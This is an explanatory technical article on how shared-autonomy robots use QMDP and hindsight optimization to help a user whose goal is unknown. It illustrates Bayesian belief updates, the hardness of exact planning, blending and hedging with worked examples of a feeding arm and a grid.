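# Hindsight optimization and QMDP for assisting a user whose goal is unknown

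## What does it mean to help without knowing the goal?

QMDP and hindsight optimization are methods for choosing a robot's next action when it must help a person without yet knowing what the person wants. They are used in shared autonomy, where a person's input and a robot's decisions together move the robot or complete the task. For example, a person might steer a wheelchair-mounted arm with a joystick while software adds to the motion. In principle, the software could use probability theory to calculate the best motion to add, but the calculation is usually impractical. Both methods solve an easier problem by choosing as though the robot will learn the person's goal right after the next step.

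A robot arm feeds someone who cannot use a fork. It holds the fork above a plate with three bites of food, and the person wants one of them. Placing the fork takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation, which engineers call degrees of freedom. The person steers with a joystick that tilts along two axes, so they can control only two degrees of freedom at a time and have to keep switching between pairs, which is slow. The arm could do most of the work alone if it were told which bite the person wanted. But it receives only joystick pushes, and early on a push to the left may fit two of the three bites about equally well.

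### When the robot knows the goal

When the bite is known, moving the arm is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the decision maker sees the full state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Work on assistance often minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards, which changes only the sign. For the feeding arm, the state x is the arm's position, an action a is a small movement, and each step costs one unit until the fork is in the right bite.

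The cost-to-go, V_g(x), is the expected total cost from now until the task is done, when the goal is g, the state is x and the robot acts as well as possible. If the fork is ten steps from a piece of carrot and no movement ever fails, the cost-to-go for the carrot is 10. The action value, Q_g(x,a), is the cost of taking one given action now and acting optimally afterwards:

Q_g(x,a) = C_g(x,a) + Σ_x′ T(x′ | x,a) V_g(x′)

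Here C_g(x,a) is the cost of the step and T(x′ | x,a) is the probability that the step leads to state x′. The action value is 1 + 9 = 10 for a step towards the carrot and 1 + 11 = 12 for a step directly away from it.

The cost-to-go in any state equals the smallest action value there, so each quantity defines the other. A computer can find both by value iteration, starting with zeros everywhere and applying the equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. For a fixed number of steps, the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which counts as easy in complexity theory.

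### When the goal is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the same model when part of the state is hidden and the decision maker must infer it from observations. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot finding its way around an office building with unreliable wheels and sensors. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. The two corners look the same, so it cannot rely on its latest observation alone. It has to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. A correctly computed belief contains everything in the robot's history that bears on its future, so the robot does not also need a log of past observations.

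Assistance is simpler than the lost robot's problem because sensors measure the positions of the arm and the food, and only the user's goal is hidden. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call this a hidden-goal MDP. Its state is a pair (x,g). The robot fully observes the physical part x but never directly sees the goal g, which the user picks from a finite set at the start and keeps to the end. The user's inputs serve as the observations, since people push the joystick differently for different bites.

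One can picture the problem as several ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same physical states. The robot is in one of these MDPs but doesn't know which. The idea also applies beyond robot arms. For example, one assistant that Fern and colleagues tested predicts which folder a computer user is looking for and offers shortcuts to it.

Other fields have arrived at much the same structure. *MOMDPs* (Chades, Carwardine and colleagues, 2021) calls it a hidden-model MDP and applies it to conserving the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) calls it a latent MDP. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies it as a multi-environment MDP with a prior, meaning that the environment is drawn once, at the start, from known probabilities.

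Since the goal never changes, the belief b(g) moves only when evidence comes in, and it moves by Bayes' rule. After an input u in state x, the new belief is

b′(g) = b(g) P(u | x,g) / Σ_h b(h) P(u | x,h)

where h runs over all the candidate goals. Suppose only two bites are left, A and B, and each starts at 0.5. A push to the left has probability 0.8 if the user wants A and 0.3 if the user wants B. After one left push, the belief in A is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, divided by 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, which gives 0.73. A second left push takes it to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. If the only other possible input is a push to the right, then a right push after two left ones brings A back down to 0.67.

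The likelihoods, here 0.8 and 0.3, usually come from a model that assumes the user acts approximately optimally for the goal. For instance, *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) assumes that the user minimizes a cost with some noise, so a goal becomes less probable when the user's path so far would be an inefficient way to reach it.

Each unreliable step can leave the office robot less sure of where it is, but because the user's goal is fixed, an assistant's uncertainty about it can only shrink or stay the same on average. Bordais and Raskin build their algorithms on this property. A particular observation can still increase the uncertainty. In their card-guessing example, a player who gives a probability of 0.75 to one of two possible decks lowers it to 0.60 after drawing the less expected card.

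### The exact solution and why it is hard

The best possible assistant would choose its actions by an equation over physical states and beliefs together:

V(x,b) = min_a [ Σ_g b(g) C_g(x,a) + Σ_x′ T(x′ | x,a) Σ_u P(u | x′,b) V(x′,b_u) ]

V(x,b) is the true optimal cost from state x with belief b. The first sum is the cost of the next step, averaged over the goals. P(u | x′,b) is the chance that the user's next input will be u, also averaged over the goals, and b_u is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after that input. (In this form the joystick only supplies evidence, and the robot's command moves the arm. If the joystick moves the arm too, the latest input becomes part of x.)

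In an invented example of the equation, bites A and B each have a 0.5 probability of being the one the user wants, and the push probabilities are the same as before. The robot can spear A, spear B, or hold still for one second to see the next push. Spearing the right bite takes 4 seconds, while spearing the wrong one first takes 10 because the robot has to go back for the other. Acting at once therefore takes 7 seconds on average.

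If the robot holds still instead, a left push arrives with probability 0.55. The belief in A then rises to 0.73, and spearing A takes 5.64 seconds on average. With probability 0.45, a right push arrives, the belief in B rises to 0.78, and spearing B takes 5.33 seconds on average. Including the second of waiting, the expected total is 1 + 0.55 × 5.64 + 0.45 × 5.33 = 6.5 seconds, so holding still is better by half a second. The fork doesn't move during the wait, so the whole benefit comes from what the robot learns. The exact equation needs no separate rule for such cases because it measures information and physical progress in the same units.

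The robot should also check whether to hold still again, which means working out costs for the beliefs that two pushes could produce, and then three. In this case it should not, since waiting another second adds more cost than it saves. The exact equation is hard to solve because the value of the current belief depends on the value of every belief that the next input could produce, and each of those depends on the beliefs that could follow it. With a known goal the computer stores one number for each physical state, whereas with a hidden goal it needs one for each combination of physical state and belief, and beliefs form a continuum.

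Kaelbling and colleagues describe another method for a fixed number of steps, which is to list every complete plan. Each plan specifies an action after every possible series of observations. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 plans for two steps, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Most of these plans are not the best choice under any belief, and good algorithms discard them early. But an arm may have to choose a movement many times a second, based on inputs with far more than two possible values.

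Better algorithms will not remove the difficulty altogether. Fern and colleagues proved that choosing optimal actions in hidden-goal MDPs is PSPACE-complete, even when the physical dynamics are deterministic. Formally, the problem is to decide whether some assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast method for all hidden-goal MDPs would therefore provide a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, and few computer scientists expect one to exist.

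Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that general POMDPs with a fixed number of steps are also PSPACE-complete. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) extended that result to problems in which an adversary picks the starting state. So in the worst case, the problem is no easier when the only hidden thing is one unchanging goal.

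The proof by Fern and colleagues turns a logic problem into an assistance problem. One example is the claim that for every value of p there is a value of q that makes both "p or q" and "not p or not q" true. Each clause becomes a possible goal. The user secretly wants one of them to be true and sets p by tossing a coin, then the assistant sets q. Since the assistant doesn't know which clause the user wants, it can be certain of success only by satisfying both, which it does here by giving q the opposite value to p. When the user and assistant take turns setting many variables, finding a strategy that never fails amounts to deciding whether a long formula of this kind is true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

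Fern and colleagues call the hard cases "quite pathological", because the user's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the knowledge. People eating lunch don't act this way, since a person who wants the carrot pushes towards it. On the usual assumptions of complexity theory, the theorem rules out a fast exact method that works for every hidden-goal MDP, but it does not establish how hard the feeding problem is.

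*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) helps to show where the hardness comes from. Its main theorems address a different problem, planning for the worst of several environments with no prior over them, but one step of the argument applies here. If chance picks one of several POMDPs, and all of them have deterministic transitions and observations, the combined problem is also a deterministic POMDP. Planning for deterministic POMDPs is in NP, which most researchers believe is smaller than PSPACE.

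The assistance problem drops to NP if both the arm and the user are deterministic, meaning that the user always gives the same input in the same situation for the same goal. Each input then either fits a goal or rules it out permanently. With three bites as the possible goals, the belief can change at most twice, and a complete plan stays short enough to write down. Fern and colleagues' hardness theorem already assumes deterministic dynamics, so the hardness must come from randomness in what the user does. Real users are noisy, so this easier case seldom applies.

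A small number of goals may help more. Bordais and Raskin note that when the number of environments is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the probability of success can be made arbitrarily close to 1. That is encouraging for a feeding robot when the plate holds three bites. But the result concerns only eventual success, and a feeding robot is meant to save the user time and effort.

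### Predict first, then act

Most shared-autonomy systems avoid the planning problem by predicting a single goal and helping only once confidence in it is high enough, an approach known as predict-then-act. Planning is then easy because assuming a single goal reduces the problem to an ordinary MDP.

The best-known version is blending. Dragan and Srinivasa have the robot pick the most probable goal, compute the command P that it would carry out for that goal, and mix it with the user's command U:

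robot action = (1 − α) U + α P

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and they propose making it depend on how good the prediction is. With α at 0.3, the motion is 70% the user's and 30% the robot's. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of blending as the typical form of shared autonomy, and the paper's own controller blends towards the single most likely goal.

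Some recent controllers use more of the belief and still reduce their help when the belief is uncertain. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), the robot's command is an average over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, but its share of the final motion depends on the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the example with bites A and B, that gap is 0 at the start, 0.45 after one left push and 0.75 after two. The controller in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) measures uncertainty by the entropy of the belief and shifts towards full manual control when the entropy is high.

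Waiting for confidence delays the robot's help, and the spearing example gives an idea of how much. Suppose the robot holds still until one bite reaches a probability of 0.9. Two right pushes are enough for B, while A takes three left pushes, and mixed pushes take longer. Averaged over all the sequences of pushes, the robot waits about 4.3 seconds. Getting the right bite then takes about 4.4 more, because about 6 per cent of its guesses are still wrong, for a total of about 8.7 seconds. The exact plan takes 6.5, and even spearing a bite at random takes only 7. A threshold of 0.7 would have reproduced the exact plan, and if mistakes were much worse, 0.9 might be too low. The right threshold depends on how bad mistakes are compared with waiting, which a rule based only on confidence leaves out. On a real arm the user keeps steering during the wait, so the time is not entirely lost, but the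 user spends it on the laborious joystick work the robot was meant to take over.

Lowering the threshold makes help start sooner but produces more wrong guesses. When Dragan and Srinivasa compared timid and aggressive assistance, users preferred aggressive assistance on tasks very hard to do by joystick alone, and timid assistance when the robot had predicted the wrong goal. Users were divided on easy tasks. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they concluded that the right mixture depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

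Users also have trouble spotting wrong guesses because they normally can't see the predicted goal. In a study with 25 participants, Belsare and colleagues kept the controller fixed and changed only whether and how the robot displayed or announced its prediction. Participants had to correct the robot less often when they received this feedback.

Whatever its threshold, a controller that waits for a clear favourite can also fail to help when the likely goals require the same movement. Suppose the three bites have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the two likely ones lie side by side at the left of the plate. The gap between the top two goals is zero, so the controller gives no help, although there is a 90 per cent chance that the fork needs to go left.

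## What do QMDP and hindsight optimization compute?

QMDP does not predict a single goal. For every action the robot could take next, it works out the cost under each goal the user might have, and then averages those costs with the belief as weights. The robot takes the action with the lowest average:

chosen action = argmin_a Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x,a)

Here argmin_a means "the action a that makes the expression after it smallest". The name QMDP combines Q, the usual letter for action values, with MDP, because the action values come from problems in which the robot knows the goal. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced the method for POMDPs in general. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied it to a robot arm that a person steers while the software is still inferring the goal.

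### The algorithm

Most of the computing can happen before the user touches the joystick.

1. For each goal g, treat the goal as known and solve the resulting MDP, for example by value iteration. Store Q_g(x,a) for every state and action.
2. Set the starting belief, for instance equal probabilities for all the goals.
3. Read the arm's position x and the user's latest input u, and update the belief by Bayes' rule.
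4. For each action a, add up b(g) Q_g(x,a) over the goals.
5. Carry out the action with the lowest total and return to step 3.

The spearing example from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Holding still takes 5 seconds in total whichever bite the user wants, because the robot wastes one second and would then need 4 more if it knew the goal. The last three columns of the table give the belief-weighted averages, in seconds, at the start, after one left push and after two.

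| Action | Cost if the goal is A | Cost if the goal is B | Average at b(A) = 0.50 | Average at b(A) = 0.73 | Average at b(A) = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear A | 4 | 10 | 7 | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Spear B | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8.36 | 9.26 |
| Hold still | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

QMDP and the exact plan both hold still at the start, but they differ after one left push. The exact plan spears A. QMDP scores waiting another second at 5 seconds and spearing A at 5.64, so the robot waits again, and it keeps waiting until one of the bites has a probability above 0.83. Averaged over all sequences of pushes, the robot needs about 7.7 seconds with QMDP, compared with 6.5 with the exact plan and 7 when it spears a bite at random.

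The mistake comes from the 5 in the bottom row. That value would be correct if the robot were certain to know the right bite one second later, but a single noisy push is not enough to identify it. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives an even smaller example of the same error, stated in rewards. An agent must guess a hidden state, and its expected reward for guessing is at most 0.5. QMDP assumes that a third action, which is not a guess, will reveal the state. It therefore assigns that action a value of γ, the discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less, and chooses it over guessing.

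These examples are unfavorable to QMDP because they let the robot put off its decision with little penalty. They still show that the rule is an approximation even in a problem with two goals and three actions.

### How much work the rule saves

Each additional goal requires solving one more MDP. Suppose an engineer divides each of the fork's six degrees of freedom into ten intervals, which gives a million states, and allows 12 small movements, one in each direction along each degree of freedom. The computer stores 12 million action values for each bite, so three bites need 36 million and four need 48 million. Once these values are computed, choosing a movement with three bites takes 36 multiplications, some additions and a comparison of 12 totals, which a computer can do many times a second.

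The MDPs are also independent, so different processors can solve them at the same time. If someone adds a fourth bite to the plate, the tables for the other three remain valid as long as the new bite does not get in the way.

Exact planning grows much faster. Littman (1996), in *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making*, a doctoral thesis, gives a geometric picture that makes the comparison easier to see. With two goals, put the belief in A on the horizontal axis and the expected cost on the vertical axis. A complete plan has one expected cost if the goal is A and another if the goal is B, so its expected cost at beliefs in between lies on a straight line. The optimal cost at each belief is the height of the lowest line there. (Littman works with rewards, so in the thesis it is the highest line.)

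The difficulty is the number of lines. Even if a computer extends only the useful plans, those that are best at some belief, the simplest methods have to construct

(number of actions) × (number of useful shorter plans)^(number of observations)

candidates each time they extend the plans by one step. With 3 actions, 10 useful plans and 6 possible observations, that is 3 million candidates. With 12 observations it is 3 trillion. Littman reports that six observations seemed to be the practical limit for these methods. The thesis also describes a faster one, the witness algorithm, which avoids constructing all the candidates, but the set of useful plans can itself become exponentially large.

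QMDP needs only one line for each action in each physical state. In the spearing example, the line for spearing A falls from 10, when the robot is sure of B, to 4, when it is sure of A. The line for holding still is flat at 5. The number of lines doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so a joystick that can report thousands of different pushes makes planning no harder.

One line per action is not always enough for optimal behaviour. Littman constructs a five-state problem in which one of the actions needs two lines. No method that uses a single line per action, including QMDP, can reproduce the optimal behaviour in that problem.

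Handling the hidden goal takes little computation with QMDP, but the physical problem remains as hard as it was. If the engineer divides each degree of freedom into 20 intervals instead of ten, the number of states for every goal rises from one million to 64 million. If a robot's problem is already too large to solve when the goal is known, QMDP doesn't help until someone finds a good approximation to Q_g.

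*Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, describes QMDP for POMDPs in general as ignoring the observations, solving the underlying MDP, and extending its solution to beliefs. In a hidden-goal MDP, the underlying MDP separates into one for each goal, so the algorithm above can solve them one at a time.

### Deriving the rule from the exact equation

The exact equation from the previous section was

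V(x,b) = min_a [ Σ_g b(g) C_g(x,a) + Σ_x′ T(x′ | x,a) Σ_u P(u | x′,b) V(x′,b_u) ]

QMDP replaces the last term, V(x′,b_u), which is hard to compute, with the expected cost for a robot that learns the goal on reaching x′, Σ_g b_u(g) V_g(x′).

After this replacement, the user's inputs drop out of the equation. Bayes' rule says that P(u | x′,b) b_u(g) is equal to b(g) P(u | x′,g). For any one goal, the probabilities of all the possible inputs add up to 1. Therefore

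Σ_u P(u | x′,b) b_u(g) = b(g)

In words, the average of the beliefs the robot might hold after the next input is the belief it holds now. In the spearing example, the belief in A after one push averages 0.55 × 0.73 + 0.45 × 0.22 = 0.5, which is where it started. What remains of the equation is

min_a Σ_g b(g) [ C_g(x,a) + Σ_x′ T(x′ | x,a) V_g(x′) ] = min_a Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x,a)

The expression on the right is the QMDP rule. The robot still uses the input probabilities to update its belief after each push, but it no longer uses them to compare actions, so QMDP does not account for whether an action would produce a revealing input.

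Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, reach the approximation in a single step, by exchanging a minimum and an expectation. A policy π is a rule that gives the robot's action for any history of positions and inputs. Write V_g^π(x) for the expected total cost of following π when the goal is g. The optimal cost is then

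V(x,b) = min_π Σ_g b(g) V_g^π(x)

The minimum stands outside the sum, so the robot must settle on one policy and use it whatever the goal turns out to be. That policy can react to the joystick, but it cannot react to the goal itself. Moving the minimum inside the sum gives the hindsight value:

V_HS(x,b) = Σ_g b(g) min_π V_g^π(x) = Σ_g b(g) V_g(x)

Each goal now has its own minimum, as if the robot could look up the goal and then choose the best policy for it. Someone makes a similar exchange when they judge last year's investments by asking which share would have been best to buy in each possible market. Each market has a best share, but investors had to choose before knowing which market was coming.

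### Why the hindsight value is never above the optimal cost

Take any policy π that a robot could follow without knowing the goal. A robot that did know the goal could follow π as well, simply by ignoring what it knew. V_g(x) is the cost of the best policy available to the informed robot, so it cannot be higher than the cost of π:

V_g^π(x) ≥ V_g(x) for every goal g

Multiplying each side by b(g) and adding over the goals gives

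Σ_g b(g) V_g^π(x) ≥ Σ_g b(g) V_g(x) = V_HS(x,b)

This is true for every policy that does not know the goal, including the best one, whose expected cost is V(x,b). So V(x,b) ≥ V_HS(x,b).

The proof uses only the fact that extra knowledge cannot hurt a decision maker who can ignore it, so it needs no assumption about how the user behaves or how the arm moves. In the spearing example, the optimal cost is 6.5 seconds, and the hindsight value is 4 seconds because the informed robot always spears the right bite at once.

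The same argument works for a single action. If the robot must take action a now and learns the goal immediately afterwards, its expected cost is Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x,a). This is never higher than the expected cost of taking a and then acting optimally with the goal still hidden. The lowest QMDP score is therefore also a lower bound on the optimal cost, and it is at least as tight as the hindsight value. In the example, the hindsight value is 4, the lowest QMDP score is 5 and the optimal cost is 6.5. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved the corresponding ordering for a single step of planning in general POMDPs, along with a bound that lies between QMDP and the exact calculation.

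QMDP never overestimates an action's cost, but it can still choose the wrong action because it underestimates some actions' costs more than others. After one left push, it scores spearing A at 5.64 seconds, which is exactly right because the robot then has nothing left to decide. It scores holding still at 5 seconds, although the true cost is about 6.3. QMDP therefore holds still when spearing A would be better.

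### One shared action, then a separate plan for each goal

QMDP chooses the action that would be optimal if the robot learned the goal immediately after taking it. In the sum Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x,a), the same action a appears in every term, so the robot must choose one next movement for all the goals. Within each Q_g, every later movement follows the best plan for goal g, which requires knowing the goal.

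Nobody actually tells the robot the goal. After each movement, it reads the joystick again, updates the belief and recalculates, and the time at which it assumes it will learn the goal moves one step later. It uses the separate plans only to evaluate the next movement, and never carries them out unless the belief has settled on one goal.

The hindsight value is instead calculated as if the robot learns the goal before it moves. This explains the gap between 4 and 5 seconds in the example. A robot that already knows the goal spears the right bite immediately, but one that will learn it after the next action does best to wait a second first.

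The opposite simplification is to assume that the robot will never learn anything more. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell describe a 2013 system by Hauser that plans this way. It looks for the trajectory with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, follows it for a while, updates the belief and then plans again. In the spearing example, holding still would have an expected time of 8 seconds under this assumption, because waiting would add a second and teach the robot nothing. The robot would therefore spear a bite at random, with an expected time of 7 seconds.

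The true optimum of 6.5 lies between the two estimates, and a similar ordering holds in every hidden-goal problem. The robot could follow a plan that ignores all future inputs, so that plan's expected cost is never below the optimum. QMDP's estimate is never above it. Which assumption does less harm depends on how quickly the user's inputs reveal the goal. Assuming that the robot will soon know the goal is fairly accurate if two or three pushes are usually enough to reveal it, but assuming that the robot will never learn it is closer to the truth when the inputs carry almost no information about the goal.

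### Two histories

QMDP came out of research on POMDPs at a time when exact planning worked only on very small problems. Littman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that existing techniques had failed to find satisfactory policies for problems with more than a dozen states. They tried several simple methods, which all found near-optimal policies for extremely small POMDPs, but none could solve a slightly larger and noisier problem based on robot navigation. A combination of two new approaches did perform well.

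QMDP did well on tiny problems but not on a somewhat larger one, so the results that introduced it were mixed. The robot in the navigation problem was uncertain about its own position, which an assistive arm can measure, so neither result directly shows how well the rule works when the only unknown is the user's goal.

Approximations were still needed more than ten years later, when Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2006) regarded exact POMDP planning as intractable for many small problems. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and Särkkä, 2025) points out that many reinforcement-learning methods for POMDPs, which learn from experience instead of planning with a given model, also make QMDP's assumption of full knowledge after a single step.

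Hindsight optimization began with communication networks, where the main unknown is future traffic. In *A framework for simulation-based network control via hindsight optimization*, Chong, Givan and Chang (2000) use a statistical model of traffic to generate traces, which are possible sequences of future events. For example, a router might have to choose which waiting packet to send first. In one trace, a burst of urgent packets arrives a moment later, while in another, no new packets arrive.

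For each trace, the method finds the best series of decisions for a controller that knew the whole trace in advance. Chong and colleagues call this series the optimal "hindsight control". The average result over many traces estimates how good the current state is, and the actual controller picks the action that leads to the best estimate. Because Chong and colleagues measure utility instead of cost, their estimate is an upper bound on the true value, for the same reason that V_HS is a lower bound on the true cost.

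This approach is practical when planning for a known future is much easier than planning for an uncertain one. Chong and colleagues found it effective on two example problems, one in scheduling several classes of traffic and the other in controlling congestion. Chang's doctoral thesis, *On-line sampling-based control for network queueing problems*, applied it to managing buffers and scheduling packets when the controller had access to only part of the network's state. That controller plans over a fixed number of steps, carries out the current action, and then plans again, much as the feeding robot does.

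*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) applied the idea to general planning problems in which actions have random results. The method samples a future by deciding beforehand how every random event will turn out, so an ordinary deterministic planner can search that future for the best plan. It repeats this for many sampled futures and averages the results. On many problems it did better than several probabilistic planners, including FF-Replan, which plans for a simplified deterministic version of the problem and replans when something unexpected happens. The paper also gives examples in which hindsight optimization goes wrong.

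By 2015, researchers had brought the two lines of work together in shared autonomy. Javdani and colleagues treat "QMDP" and "hindsight optimization" as two names for one method in both of their papers. This is correct for the problem they study, but in general the methods differ in ways that can change what a robot does.

### When the two methods disagree

A robot in a corridor has to reach another part of a building. It can take the stairs, which always get it there at a cost of 3, or go on at no cost to a pair of doors and choose one. After it chooses, a fair coin flip determines which door was the right one. The right door costs nothing and the wrong door costs 10.

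Whichever door the robot picks, it has an even chance of incurring a cost of 10, so going on has an expected cost of 5. The stairs have a cost of 3 and are the better choice. QMDP also computes 5 for going on and selects the stairs, because for a fully observed problem it is just the ordinary MDP solution. Nothing in this problem is hidden, since the coin has not landed when the robot makes its decisions.

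Hindsight optimization samples the coin toss in advance. The left door is correct in half of the sampled futures and the right door in the other half. In each future, the planner goes through the correct door at no cost. The average cost is 0, which is lower than the stairs' cost of 3, so the robot walks past the stairs. At the doors, it has to choose before the toss, and its average cost is 5. More samples would not help because every sample gives a cost of 0.

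The two methods' estimates differ because they assume different things will become known. QMDP assumes the robot will soon observe the present state, but it still averages over future chance events. Hindsight optimization, in the form used for networks and probabilistic planning, treats those events as known too. Extra knowledge can lower the estimated cost but never raise it, so the hindsight estimate for an action is never above the QMDP estimate, and neither exceeds the true cost.

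QMDP fails in the same way if someone tosses the coin before the robot sets out and keeps it covered until the robot has gone through a door. The robot still cannot tell which door is right, and the stairs are still the best choice, with a cost of 3. But the result of the toss is now part of the hidden state, which QMDP assumes the robot will know after its next step. If the robot did know the result, going on would have a cost of 0 either way. QMDP therefore gives going on a cost of 0, and the robot passes the stairs.

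A user's goal is like the covered coin, because the person has already decided which bite they want but the robot cannot see the decision. QMDP handles future chance events correctly and hindsight optimization does not, but this advantage therefore does not protect against errors about the goal.

The two methods therefore coincide when the goal is the only unknown and every action has a predictable result. The goal then determines the whole future, so sampling futures amounts to sampling goals from the belief. With three bites on the plate, the robot doesn't need to sample, because it can calculate the cost for each bite and weight it by b(g), as QMDP does.

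The user's joystick inputs complicate this slightly. If they are noisy and also move the arm, the arm's future motion depends partly on chance. A strict hindsight planner would treat all future inputs as known in advance, whereas QMDP would average over them. The 2017 paper by Javdani and colleagues describes that averaging as the standard QMDP approach, but their experiments use a simpler calculation, which assumes that the user stops giving inputs and the robot finishes the task alone. Their model of the arm's motion is deterministic, so under this assumption the goal is the only random factor in the cost, and hindsight optimization and QMDP give the same scores.

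## How can one action help with several goals?

If one action makes progress towards several of the user's possible goals, a robot can help by taking it without knowing which goal is the right one. Choosing such an action is called hedging. QMDP needs no special rule for hedging, because an action with a high value under every goal also has a high average value.

In a small example, the robot's hand starts at (0,0) on a grid, where the first number counts squares east and the second counts squares north. The user wants either A, at (−2,4), or B, at (2,4), each six moves away. The hand can move one square north, south, east or west at a cost of 1, or wait for one step at a cost of 0.5. The robot assigns probability p to A being the user's goal.

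A move north leaves the hand five moves from A and five from B. Its action value is 1 + 5 = 6 for both goals, so its average is 6 whatever p is. A move west leaves the hand five moves from A but seven from B, which gives it a score of

6p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 2p

This is above 6 unless the robot is certain of A. East scores 6 + 2p, waiting scores 6.5 and south scores 8. The robot therefore goes north without knowing the goal, and does so again from (0,1), (0,2) and (0,3) for the same reason. If the user's inputs have identified the goal by the time the hand reaches (0,4), the robot finishes the task in two more moves. The total is 6, the same as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

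The reason is easier to see after splitting each score into two parts. Call Q_g(x,a) − V_g(x) the detour of action a for goal g. It is the extra cost of taking that action instead of the best one for g. Then

Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x,a) = Σ_g b(g) V_g(x) + Σ_g b(g) [Q_g(x,a) − V_g(x)]

The first sum is the hindsight value, which is the same for every action, so QMDP picks the action with the smallest average detour.

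| Action | Detour from (0,0) if the goal is A | Detour from (0,0) if the goal is B | Detour from (0,4) if the goal is A | Detour from (0,4) if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| West | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| East | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| South | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At (0,0), moving north is not a detour for either goal, so no other action is better, whatever the assistant believes about the user's goal. At (0,4), every action is a detour for at least one goal, so the best action depends on that belief.

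Hedging also works when an action suits most of the likely goals but not all of them. On the plate from the first section, two bites side by side at the left had a probability of 0.45 each, and a controller that waited for a clear favourite gave no help. Suppose a step to the left adds a detour of 2 if the user wants the third bite, which has a probability of 0.10, and no detour if the user wants either of the other two. The average detour is 0.2, so QMDP moves the fork left at once.

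### Waiting, guessing and sampling

Other controllers use the same belief differently. To compare them on the grid, suppose that p stays at 0.6 for four steps and then the user's inputs reveal the goal. The QMDP robot goes north for those four steps, and its total cost is 6.

For a predict-then-act robot that waits for higher confidence, the four steps of waiting add 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the journey adds 6, for a total of 8. The robot never makes a wrong move, but it has made no progress by the time it learns the goal.

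A robot that acts on its best guess heads for A. If it goes west first, it reaches (−2,0) after two moves. If the user's inputs then show that the goal is B, the hand is eight moves away from it, for a total of 10. The total is still 10 if the inputs show this two moves later, because the robot spends those moves going north, which brings it closer to both goals. With a 60 per cent chance of being right, the robot takes 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6 moves on average.

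The best-guess robot could also have gone north first, for a cost of only 6. But a robot that considers only A has no reason to prefer that route, because all 15 shortest routes to A have the same cost. If it picks one at random, its average cost is about 7.1. Considering the less likely goal helps a planner even when its best guess is right, because it breaks ties between routes that are equally good for the more likely goal.

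Javdani and colleagues cite a similar comparison from research on avoiding pedestrians. A planner that used the whole distribution over a pedestrian's possible destinations did better than one that used only the most likely destination. The first planner used a general POMDP solver, so the result supports using the whole distribution but doesn't test QMDP.

Assisting only with the most likely goal is still common. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for kitchen work in which a large language model keeps proposing new goals, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate. The system updates the probability of each goal from the user's joystick inputs. It assists with the most likely one by mixing that goal's command with the user's, and returns full control to the user if the inputs fit none of the goals.

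Averaging would be harder to add to such a system than to a robot reaching for bites of food. For each goal, the language model writes a short program that produces the robot's next command. That is enough for a controller that acts on its best guess of the goal, but QMDP also requires a measure of how bad a command suited to the oven would be if the user wanted the plate, and these programs don't provide one.

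A third possibility is to draw one goal at random, using the belief as the probabilities, and act for that goal. On the grid, a robot that draws once and moves sideways first picks the wrong goal 48 per cent of the time, and each wrong pick adds 4 to its total. Its total averages about 7.9, slightly more than that of the robot that always acts for the most likely goal. If it draws again before every move, it may step west and then immediately back east.

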